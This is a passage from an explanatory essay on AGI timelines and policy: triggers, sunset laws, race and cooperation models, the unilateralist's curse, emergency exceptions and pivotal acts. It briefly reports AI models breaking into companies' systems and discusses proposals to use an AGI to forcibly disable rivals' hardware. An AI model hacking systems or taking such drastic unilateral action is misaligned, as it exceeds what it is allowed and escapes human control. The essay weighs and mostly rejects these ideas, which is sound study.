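The stronger measures Clark considered could backfire if timelines turned out to be longer. Extreme security would make life miserable for staff and slow their work, and companies might eventually abandon it. A law requiring outside tests before release would add costs and could provoke a political backlash. If campaigners demonstrated a dangerous misuse of AI to get politicians' attention, they could give criminals ideas, and people might ignore later warnings if the danger did not materialize. Clark did not say which of these measures he would choose.

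Most of these measures are much milder than those other people defend by citing short timelines. A legislature could repeal a testing law, and a company could relax its security. Only the public demonstration would be truly irreversible, since nobody can make a dangerous idea secret again. Someone who fears AGI would oppose part of Clark's "no regret" list on any timeline, because more chips and electricity may bring AGI closer. The extra chips and electricity would also benefit Anthropic.

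People who disagree about how fast AI will change the world can still agree on some policies. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, published in November 2025, was written jointly by *AI 2027* contributors and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect slower change. Both sides want governments to require openness from developers, support independent audits and keep track of AI progress. They also oppose letting AI run critical systems on its own or improve itself without anyone monitoring it. Such agreement is a better sign that a policy suits many timelines than one person's claim that it does.

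### Triggers agreed in advance

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024 because he was not confident enough that the dangers were close. But he said publicly that he would change his mind if models became able to reflect on their reasoning and correct their mistakes. OpenAI then released o1, its first reasoning model, and after a few weeks he concluded that it met his condition. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, he says this is partly why he supported a later bill, SB 53.

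Because Ball had stated his condition beforehand, he could not easily explain away the new evidence. California responded more slowly. SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose information, became law about a year after o1 appeared. For someone who expects AGI in three years, a year is a third of the time available.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for rethinking plans based on longer timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI carrying out more than half of AI research. If METR's horizons keep growing at the current pace from November's 27 hours, they will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027, though real projects may take longer. Even so, a government that favors the first trigger should probably decide soon how it will respond.

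Governments that prepare now can wait longer before doing anything drastic, because a trigger for action has to come early enough for people to act on it. Suppose the danger begins when AI can do tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours, and a government needs twelve months to set up inspections. If the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in that time, so the trigger should be at 200 hours. If the doubling time fell to two months, the trigger would have to be at about 31 hours, barely above today's level. But if officials prepared in advance and could start inspections within three months, they could wait until about 1,100 hours at the current pace.

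It can also be unclear whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic's tests, for example, could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. People can also rewrite a trigger as they approach it. Greenblatt thinks companies should generally avoid weakening a safety policy just as it is about to apply, because outsiders may not have time to understand the change and object. A law would be harder to rewrite at the last minute than a company's policy, but mistakes in it would also be harder to correct.

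### Laws that expire

Legislators can limit the harm from a false alarm by giving a law an expiry date, because supporters then need a majority to keep the law, whereas otherwise opponents would need one to repeal it. Suppose an expiry date halved the harm the drastic step does if AGI doesn't come early, from 8 units to 4, without reducing its benefit if AGI does. The step's expected value would rise from −2.6 to 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = +0.2, which is slightly better than doing nothing but still worse than cheap preparations, at +0.8.

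Laws with expiry dates do not always end when planned. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004, after the ten years Congress had set. But in 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance powers that it had set to expire at the end of 2005.

The end date is also hard to choose. A two-year ban on training more powerful models would end in late 2028 if Congress passed it now, perhaps when the danger was greatest. Lawmakers could instead let the ban continue only if an independent body found that specific dangers remained. This would tie the law to evidence about AI but give that body a great deal of power and make it a target for lobbying.

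### Making society harder to break

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more emphasis on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defense besides making the models safe, and they call resilience the most neglected. For example, a hospital that can keep working without its computers is better protected against any cyberattack by a person or an AI, whether it happens in 2027 or 2040.

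They also think institutions need serious reform, because human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI transforms society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason some important fields adopt AI decades after its invention. If that remains true, society will have more time to adapt than forecasts of AI capabilities suggest.

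According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. For instance, restricting powerful models to a few companies could deprive people of tools they need to defend themselves. The critic replies that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

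Kapoor and colleagues take self-improving AI seriously enough to look for early warnings. They plan to test regularly whether AI systems can do open-ended research, and say that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers in their first test. Governments could use such results alongside METR's, since the two measure different abilities. Resilience would help least if a superintelligent AI tried to defeat every defense. It is more useful against accidents, criminals and weaker AI, which could do great damage on any timeline.

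### Are these measures too weak?

If AGI is very close, most of these measures may come too late. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes this objection to Amodei, who wants to begin with transparency laws and use the evidence to design stricter rules. The article calls this approach "dangerously naive" for someone who expects powerful AI in a year or two. Sarma and colleagues concede that events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend if AGI arrives within four years, but they see this as a reason to hurry.

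In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore calls for a much stronger first step, an indefinite pause regardless of when AGI might arrive. If AGI would be dangerous whenever it came, the benefit of a pause may depend little on the date, but the drawbacks do depend on it. A pause that begins fifteen years too early could mean fifteen years without better medicines and other benefits, and the public might lose patience before the dangerous period began.

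The objection is strongest if a drastic step would avert much of the damage. In the example above, the step averts only 10 of the 100 units of damage from early AGI, so the government loses little by choosing modest preparations instead. If the step averted 60, its expected value would be 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 8 = +12.4, far better than preparing.

A strong measure can also be reversible. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September and resumed within two weeks. A government with the legal power and the inspectors needed to order such pauses could act forcefully without committing itself for years.

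Triggers can still fail if a company makes a sudden advance that outsiders cannot see. Regulators could reduce this risk by making missing evidence a trigger too. For example, a company that could not show by a set date how much of its research was done by AI would have to stop training larger models until it could. Some companies would stop needlessly, but a halt of a few weeks would do much less damage than a permanent ban based on the same uncertainty.

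## What happens when many actors each think time is short?

The engineer who is considering a leak is probably not the only person who has seen the test results. Suppose nine colleagues have seen them too, and that a leak would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a leak would help. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. There is therefore about a 40% chance that at least one of them leaks, compared with 5% for any one person.

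In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named a problem that arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step alone. The person with the most optimistic estimate then decides for everybody. The problem is worse when nobody can undo the step. In 1859 many landowners could have released wild rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin did, thinking that a few would do little harm, and the rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

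A widely shared belief in a short timeline could make mistaken drastic steps much more likely, because it gives everyone the same reason to think that such a step is justified and that there will be no second chance. Suppose ten people each decide independently whether to leak information about an AI system. If the belief raised each person's chance of wrongly leaking from 5% to 15%, the chance of at least one such leak would rise from about 40% to 80%. The ten would also have less time to compare notes, so anyone who had misread the system's test results would be less likely to find out before acting. This assumes that the shared belief misleads people. If AGI really is close, some steps that would otherwise do harm become worth taking.

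Belief in a deadline may have led Joseph Rotblat to share a dangerous idea in 1939. He had realized that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion and decided to tell nobody, as other physicists may also have done. After war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say that this started Britain's bomb project, which probably gives Rotblat too much credit. A memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did more to persuade the government in 1940. But Frisch and Peierls also feared a German bomb, so Rotblat's silence would not have kept the secret for long.

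The 40% figure depends on people making their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all read the same forecasts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that those forecasts are badly wrong. If they are, each person has a 50% chance of misjudging the leak, and otherwise nobody misjudges it. Each person's overall chance of error is still 5%, but the chance that anyone leaks falls to about 10%. When the forecasts are wrong, however, about five people will want to leak at once. The extra leaks add little harm, since the first one does most of the damage, but simultaneous errors would matter a great deal if the ten were governments deciding whether to start crash programs to build AGI.

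### Asking what the others would do

Bostrom and colleagues want people in this position to be less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. The obvious way is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But people may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the step they disagree about is sharing the information.

People can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by requiring a margin of safety. In one of the paper's examples, two actors should each act only if the benefit looks at least about half as large as the typical error in their estimates. With four actors, it should look at least as large as that error. If the engineer and her nine colleagues all used the larger margin, and their errors followed a bell curve, each person's chance of wrongly leaking would fall from 5% to 0.4%, and the chance that anyone leaks would fall from 40% to 4%. They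 would also pass up some leaks that would have done good.

A third approach is to follow the group's decision whatever one privately believes, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". That could mean obeying an existing law, holding a majority vote or, if a vote is impossible, imagining how one would go. If each of the ten has an independent 5% chance of wrongly favoring a leak, the chance that at least six do is about three in a million. A vote helps much less if they all rely on the same doubtful forecast, lowering the risk only from 10% to about 4%. People who share a short timeline should therefore consult someone who doesn't.

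Consulting other actors takes time, but sometimes only months. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. It held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines. Someone who expects AGI in three years would have time for a delay like that. If they expected it in six months, the delay would be too long, but they could still imagine how the other actors would vote, or insist on a margin before acting.

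Some people have been right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to it would presumably have voted against leaking it. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that such cases are typical. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may favor people who defied the majority, but suspect that we remember their successes better than their failures. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, stresses that the curse does not affect everyone who acts alone, since people can allow for it.

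The engineer has another reason not to defer completely to her colleagues. In the model, everyone cares only about the common good, but in practice some of her colleagues may be keeping quiet to protect their jobs or their shares. That would make their silence weaker evidence that a leak would do harm.

### When one refusal is enough

The same arithmetic applies when a good step needs everyone's consent. Suppose ten governments must all sign a treaty to pause AI development, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. There is then a 40% chance that at least one refuses and the treaty fails. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Their remedies work here too, so a government about to block a plan that all the others support should consider whether it is the one mistaken.

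Negotiators can reduce the risk by letting the treaty take effect without every signature. If any eight of the ten were enough, the chance of failure would fall to about 1%. But a pause that left out two of the leading AI powers might be worth little, and a short timeline leaves less time to bring them in later. Some supporters may then lose patience and act alone.

### Why a near end weakens cooperation

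Even people who judge a situation correctly may fail to cooperate if each can gain by cheating. Economists study this with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI companies have agreed to test their models thoroughly before releasing them. In each round, each company gets 3 points if both keep the agreement and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each company does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

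If they play repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good once the other cheats. Let δ be the probability that there will be another round. A company that keeps cooperating with a cooperative partner can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A company that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good if

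3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 50% for cooperating to be worth as much as cheating. Cooperating is worth more when δ is 85% (20 versus 10.7) but less when δ is 30% (4.3 versus 5.4).

If AGI ended the game, a hazard of 15% a year would still keep δ well above the level needed for cooperation, provided each round lasted a year. But a round lasts as long as it takes to catch a cheat. If that takes five years, δ falls to 0.85⁵, or 44%, and the threat is too weak to deter cheating. With these payoffs and a constant hazard, the companies must be able to detect cheating in less than the median time to AGI, just over four years here. Faster inspections can therefore make up for a shorter timeline.

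A larger prize for cheating makes cooperation harder. If cheating brought 21 instead of 5, perhaps because it could win the race outright, δ would have to be at least 90%. A hazard of 15% would then be too high even with yearly inspections.

Cooperation would be even harder if everyone knew the exact date of AGI. Two companies should both expect cheating in the last round, because nobody can punish it afterward. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

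In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) tested this theory on 390 students in Los Angeles, who played prisoner's dilemmas for money in anonymous pairs. In half the sessions, someone rolled a die after each round to decide whether the pair would continue. Students cooperated 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was one half and 38% when it was three quarters.

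In the other sessions, students knew that their games would last exactly one, two or four rounds, matching the expected lengths of the dice games. In the first round, 46% cooperated if the game had a three in four chance of continuing, compared with 35% if they knew it would last four rounds. By the fourth round, the figures were 35% and 11%. The students evidently responded to the chance of another round, as well as to how long they expected to play.

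Dal Bó also compared two sets of payoffs. By the same calculation, cooperation needed a continuation probability of at least 54% with the first set and 45% with the second. When the actual probability was 50%, both students cooperated in 3.2% of rounds with the first set and 18.8% with the second.

A real chance of meeting again makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. Even when that chance was three quarters, and both sets of payoffs allowed cooperation, players chose to cheat most of the time. In a later experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), each participant played between 23 and 77 repeated games. When the payoffs could not sustain cooperation, it fell to low levels as players gained experience. Even when the payoffs could sustain it, experienced players had difficulty cooperating.

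Experiments in which students play strangers for a few cents are a poor guide to how company leaders would behave. Leaders who know each other, and expect to deal with each other after AGI, might cooperate more, though they also have far more to gain by cheating. They may also disagree about δ. A company that thinks AGI is decades away may still cheat if it believes its rival expects AGI next year, because it then expects the rival to cheat.

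### Two models of an AI race

Teams in a race are tempted to skip safety work to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of "enmity", e, which measures how much they mind a rival's success. At e = 1, they mind it as much as a disaster.

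If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1. At that value, dropping every precaution could make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
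|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In these examples, the danger increases with more teams, more hostility, and more information about rivals' progress. Information adds to the danger because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Publishing measurements of each company's progress could therefore increase the danger, even though regulators need those measurements. The proposal to deter AGI projects by threatening sabotage has the same problem, because it requires rivals to watch each other.

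The model doesn't include dates, so it can't directly show whether short timelines are dangerous. They would increase the risk if they made rivals more hostile, or if the time saved by doing less safety work mattered more near the end of the race (a lower μ). They would reduce the risk if they left fewer teams with a chance of catching up.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) vary how soon the race ends in *To regulate or not*. In the basic version, two teams compete for a large prize B, which takes W rounds of work to win, and share a smaller income b from their products in each round. A careful team pays for precautions. A team that skips them saves that money and works s times as fast, but it has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, teams copy the strategies that earn the most.

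When the race is short, the prize far outweighs product income. Suppose careless teams work s = 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Two careless teams then earn 1.5 × (1 − p) times as much per round as two careful ones, so both would do better to be careful if p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%. But a careless team that meets a careful one finishes first and takes the whole prize, so in the model careful behavior wins out only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though both teams would gain if everyone were careful.

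In a long race, income from products matters more relative to the prize for winning. Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000 and an income of 4 per round. Spread over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, but over a million rounds it is worth 0.01. With a 60% risk of disaster, careless teams dominate short races but lose out to careful teams in long ones. If the risk is above about 80%, teams are careful in both. A shorter race therefore makes it more attractive to cut safety mainly when the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

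If the risk of disaster in a short race is below 33%, both teams do better by being careless, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules could then do more harm than good. But they count only the racers' gains and losses. They get similar results for short races when a disaster also hurts the other teams, but they leave out everyone outside the race. If careless development could kill those people, society would want precautions at much lower levels of risk.

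The dilemma in short races depends heavily on assuming that the winner takes everything. Even if careless teams were only 10% faster, the dilemma would arise at any level of risk from 9% to 70%, because a team that wins by a day gets the same prize as one that wins by a year. With more than two teams, the range is wider. If the runner-up could sell a similar product a few months later, teams would have less reason to cut corners.

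The model also assumes that carelessness saves time. OpenAI's pauses after its security incidents suggest that it can also cause delays. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the competition between the United States and China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing.

### How talk of a race can start one

The teams in Han and colleagues' model face a race of known length, but real companies and governments have to guess the length, partly from what their rivals say. Suppose two countries both expect AGI in ten years, and one announces that it will get there in five. The other can't check this, so it doubles its spending, and the first then doubles its own. If the extra spending brings AGI in six years, the announcement will look almost right, although it would have been badly wrong if nobody had believed it.

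*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including weaker safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. The think tank CNAS (2019) warned that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems. An expert quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* says that when nobody knows where the finish line is, the only rule is never to slow down or help anyone else.

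Warnings about AI may encourage competition just as boasts do. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial carried by the AI Now Institute, argues that presenting AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for control of it. A safety campaigner who says superintelligence is three years away and could overpower any army may frighten some officials into caution and persuade others that their country must have it first.

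According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT launched: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes similar beliefs and explains that they make maximum speed look like the only rational policy. The date is only part of this argument, since an official who expects AGI in 2028 but thinks other countries will have it by 2029 has much less reason to hurry.

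China's government does not seem to have been racing for AGI in this sense. Transformer reports that its main AI plan focuses on using AI throughout the economy and never mentions AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power. But American rhetoric may be changing the debate there. In 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that began by describing a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

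This evidence shows that talk of a race is common and politically useful, but not that it has caused one. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. He also co-wrote the paper on which the Transformer article is based, so the article is not independent support for his view. Race rhetoric does not depend on believing in short timelines. Several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is imminent but still talk about winning, which for them means getting the world to use American technology.

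### When fear makes agreement easier

A shared sense of danger can make cooperation possible even if there will be no future rounds. Suppose that if either of the two AI companies cheats, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement is then worth an average of 2.5 instead of 5, and keeping the agreement is worth more, at 3. With these payoffs, the temptation to cheat disappears once the risk of disaster is above 40%.

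The companies still need some trust, because a company that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. If the risk of disaster is 50%, each company should keep the agreement only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to keep it. If the risk is 80%, a 9% chance that the other will keep it is enough. In Han and colleagues' model, teams also choose safety in short races when the risk is high enough.

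The Cold War offers some support for this. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) says the superpowers agreed to reduce their arsenals because both wanted stability and lower risks, and suggests that similar reasoning could make the AI race safer. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both governments into setting up a hotline and agreeing to ban most nuclear tests the next year. These agreements were useful but limited. The Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s, and large reductions took much longer than three years.

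Fear of AGI makes an agreement more likely only if each side is afraid of what it might build itself. An official who fears only a rival's AGI still expects to gain by racing. Transformer mentions press reports that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI in 2026. If those talks take place, evidence of each side losing control of its own models would probably do more to bring about an agreement than a shared forecast of when AGI will arrive.

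## Does an imminent danger justify breaking rules?

Someone who thinks there is no time to negotiate may decide to break a rule instead. Law and ethics make exceptions for emergencies. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin, and most people think a country may fire first on an army that is about to attack it. These exceptions depend partly on the danger being imminent, and people with short AGI timelines sometimes argue that the danger from AGI is imminent too. But judges, diplomats and philosophers usually require other conditions to be met as well.

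### What counts as an emergency

Many legal systems have a necessity defense for people who break a law to prevent a greater harm. In California, defendants must show that they acted in an emergency they had not substantially contributed to, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided, and reasonably believed that the act was necessary. English judges were stricter in 1884, when they found two shipwrecked sailors guilty of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, even though the sailors were close to starving.

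Lawyers often start from the *Caroline* case when judging whether an imminent danger justifies a state's use of force. In 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Some lawyers think the UN Charter is stricter and allows self-defense only after an attack has begun.

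The philosopher Michael Walzer described a more extreme exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that in a "supreme emergency" a government may deliberately kill innocent people. The danger must be imminent and as terrible as a Nazi victory, and there must be no other way to avert it. Walzer thought Britain may have met these conditions when it began bombing German cities, because it had few other ways to fight. Britain no longer had that excuse by 1942, because the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, but most of the bombing came later. He also thought that leaders who use the exception are still guilty of wrongdoing.

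### A promise, a data center and a blocked door

The table gives rough verdicts on three steps that people might defend by saying AGI is near. The conditions of the necessity defense and the *Caroline* test are useful in all three cases, although the necessity defense was not designed for corporate promises, nor the *Caroline* test for activists.

| Step | Necessity defense | *Caroline* test | Supreme emergency |
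|---|---|---|---|
| A company breaks a promise to stop training | Weak: it could keep the promise, and it helped create the race | Fails: it has months to deliberate | Fails, unless its own AI would very probably prevent a catastrophe |
| A state strikes a foreign data center | Fails while talks or inspections might work | Met only with strong evidence that disaster is very close | Possible, if a strike would really end the danger |
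| An activist blocks a company's entrance | Usually fails: there are legal alternatives, and a blockade achieves little | Fails: activists plan blockades in advance | Not needed, because a blockade kills nobody |

Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of Stop AI, took part in a blockade of OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity. A jury convicted her of trespassing, interfering with a business and two other offenses, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The jury either never heard the necessity argument or was not persuaded by it. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail and had about a week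 left to serve.

Judges often keep the necessity defense from juries. The Intercept (2023) describes a California judge who barred it in the trial of Wayne Hsiung, an animal rights activist, although the cruelty he alleged was already happening. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled out the defense for protesters who break a law they don't object to, such as trespass law, partly because they can always lobby Congress. In 2021, however, Washington State's supreme court allowed a pastor who had blocked a railway line to argue that lawful campaigning against coal and oil trains had failed.

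Opponents of AI companies have lawful options. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a San Francisco court on behalf of Public Citizen and three other groups, seeks an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Courts can grant a preliminary injunction within weeks if the plaintiffs are likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, so a lawsuit may be fast enough even for someone who expects AGI in three years. The engineer who is thinking of leaking test results to a newspaper, where a rival could read them, may also have a better option. If her job includes assessing serious risks, California's SB 53 protects her when she reports a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general.

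A company that breaks its promise because a careless rival is catching up has a weaker excuse. It could keep the promise and ask governments to restrain the rival. It also profits from breaking the promise, which should make everyone, including its own staff, more suspicious of it. Changing a promise openly in advance, as Anthropic did, is less serious than breaking it in secret, because governments and employees get a chance to respond.

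A state considering a strike can easily meet the requirement of proportionality. Suppose bombing a data center has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, which is an expected toll of 20 million deaths. With eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point would save as many lives on average. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely will therefore find almost any strike proportionate. They should still hold back if the strike wouldn't work or if something less violent might.

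### Is AGI in a few years "imminent"?

The danger from AGI is not imminent in Daniel Webster's sense, which requires a threat that leaves "no moment for deliberation". Even a 15% chance of AGI arriving within a year is only about 0.04% a day, which leaves time to deliberate. The daily chance of a catastrophe is lower still, because AGI could arrive without causing one.

But requiring an imminent danger can be too strict. Suppose a kidnapper tells a prisoner he will kill her in a week, and her only chance to escape by force is tonight. Few people would tell her to wait until the danger is closer. The necessity defense in the Model Penal Code, an influential guide for American lawmakers, does not mention imminence. Walzer also relaxed Webster's standard for first strikes. He thought Israel was justified in attacking Egypt in 1967 because Egypt had shown hostile intent and was actively preparing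 for war, and waiting would have greatly increased the risk.

On this view, the last good opportunity to act matters more than the date of the danger, so a short timeline is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify breaking rules. An official who expects superintelligence in ten years may still have their last chance to act now if a rival is about to move its project underground.

People can also misjudge last chances. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, arguing that it had to act before the reactor started up because bombing it later would spread radiation. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and some scholars think it drove Iraq to expand its nuclear work in secret.

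None of these tests sets a minimum probability. Experts disagree so much about AGI that many different fears are reasonable. If reasonable fear were enough to justify breaking rules, a person who fears extinction could claim the right to sabotage a company, and someone who thinks delay will cause millions of deaths could claim the same right to evade a ban. A disputed forecast is a good reason for a legislature to act, because legislators can hear both sides and change the law later, but it is a much weaker reason for one person to override everyone else.

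### One act to end the danger

Some AI safety researchers have considered a far more drastic exception called a "pivotal act", a single action that decisively improves humanity's prospects, such as using the first safe AGI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nothing mild would be enough. His example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that companies use to train AI. He would accept an AGI that could carry out such a task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thought everyone would probably die otherwise.

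Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, had heard dozens of people argue that the first company to build safe AGI should forcibly shut down the others, and at least a dozen of them were serious. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that the world must not let unsafe projects continue, but he denies that the company has to stop them itself. Well before it has AGI, the company could show alarming new capabilities to influential outsiders, who could help regulate everyone building it.

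Critch's main objection is that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. They would find it hard to work with other institutions and, as the team grew, would start to distrust each other. Rivals who heard about the plan would fear for their safety and race harder. Once the team had a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before anyone could interfere. Short timelines would add to that pressure.

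*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) proposes that many institutions bring about the change together. For example, states and companies could build a network of devices that disable any hardware running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Another critic, in the LessWrong discussion of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, complained that Critch had never shown that getting the major governments to cooperate would be easier.

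Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work among many institutions does not remove the need for force, but it does make one team's mistake less likely to decide the outcome. Critch's prediction about outsiders has been fairly accurate so far. AI models broke into real companies' systems in 2026, and legislators responded with bills to ban superintelligence, although none has become law.

### Why keep a rule that seems wrong?

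Yudkowsky judges actions by their consequences, yet he wrote some of the best-known arguments in the AI safety community against breaking moral rules. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he argues that people run on "corrupted hardware", meaning that evolution has made us good at sincerely believing we are seizing power for everyone's benefit when we are really doing it for our own. So when a forbidden act seems justified, that is only weak evidence that it is.

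A person's judgment that breaking a serious rule is justified could be weak evidence that it is. Suppose breaking the rule is right in 1% of situations, and someone recognizes 90% of those but also sees a justification in 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 situations, they will see a justification correctly in 90 and mistakenly in 495. So when breaking the rule seems right to them, it is right only about 15% of the time.

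*Ethical Injunctions* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that even if a careful person allows for this bias and calculates again, the second calculation may be corrupt too. Yudkowsky noticed that people who think they have outgrown ordinary ethics always want looser rules rather than stricter ones. They also tend to ignore rare disasters that their own model leaves out.

Yudkowsky leaves open whether rules have exceptions. In 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany's nuclear program. A watchman had caught them on board and let them go, believing they were hiding from the Gestapo. They didn't warn him, and 18 people died. Yudkowsky writes that he "can't say a word against it", though he acknowledges that Germany very likely would not have built a bomb anyway. The saboteurs could not have known that, and people acting on a forecast of AGI will rarely know how close AGI is.

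Breaking rules also damages trust in people who had no part in the decision. Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he was getting rich to give his money away, took billions of dollars from customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Whatever his motives, FTX's collapse in 2022 damaged the reputation of effective altruism and ended a fund that had been paying for AI safety research.

Others may also copy the exception. If the United States bombed a Chinese data center because it believed AGI was near, China could use the same argument to bomb an American one, and any government could justify an attack by publishing a forecast that AGI was near.

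### "Only law can prevent extinction"

After the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home, critics asked why people who expect AI to cause human extinction don't all support such attacks. Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* argues that consistent utilitarians would eventually have to consider extreme measures if peaceful ones failed, though the movement's leaders condemned this attack.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that unlawful violence would not work. If someone stopped one researcher or ruined one company, others would buy the same chips and carry on. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however desperate the parent is. He adds that attacks drive away the public and politicians, whose support a worldwide ban would need.

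He does support force by states. He wants a treaty that would gather the specialized chips in a limited number of data centers under international supervision. If a country defied the ban and diplomacy failed, he believes the treaty's members should be willing to destroy its data center with conventional weapons, even if the country were nuclear-armed North Korea. He thinks such force differs from terrorism because everyone would know the rule in advance and could avoid punishment by obeying it.

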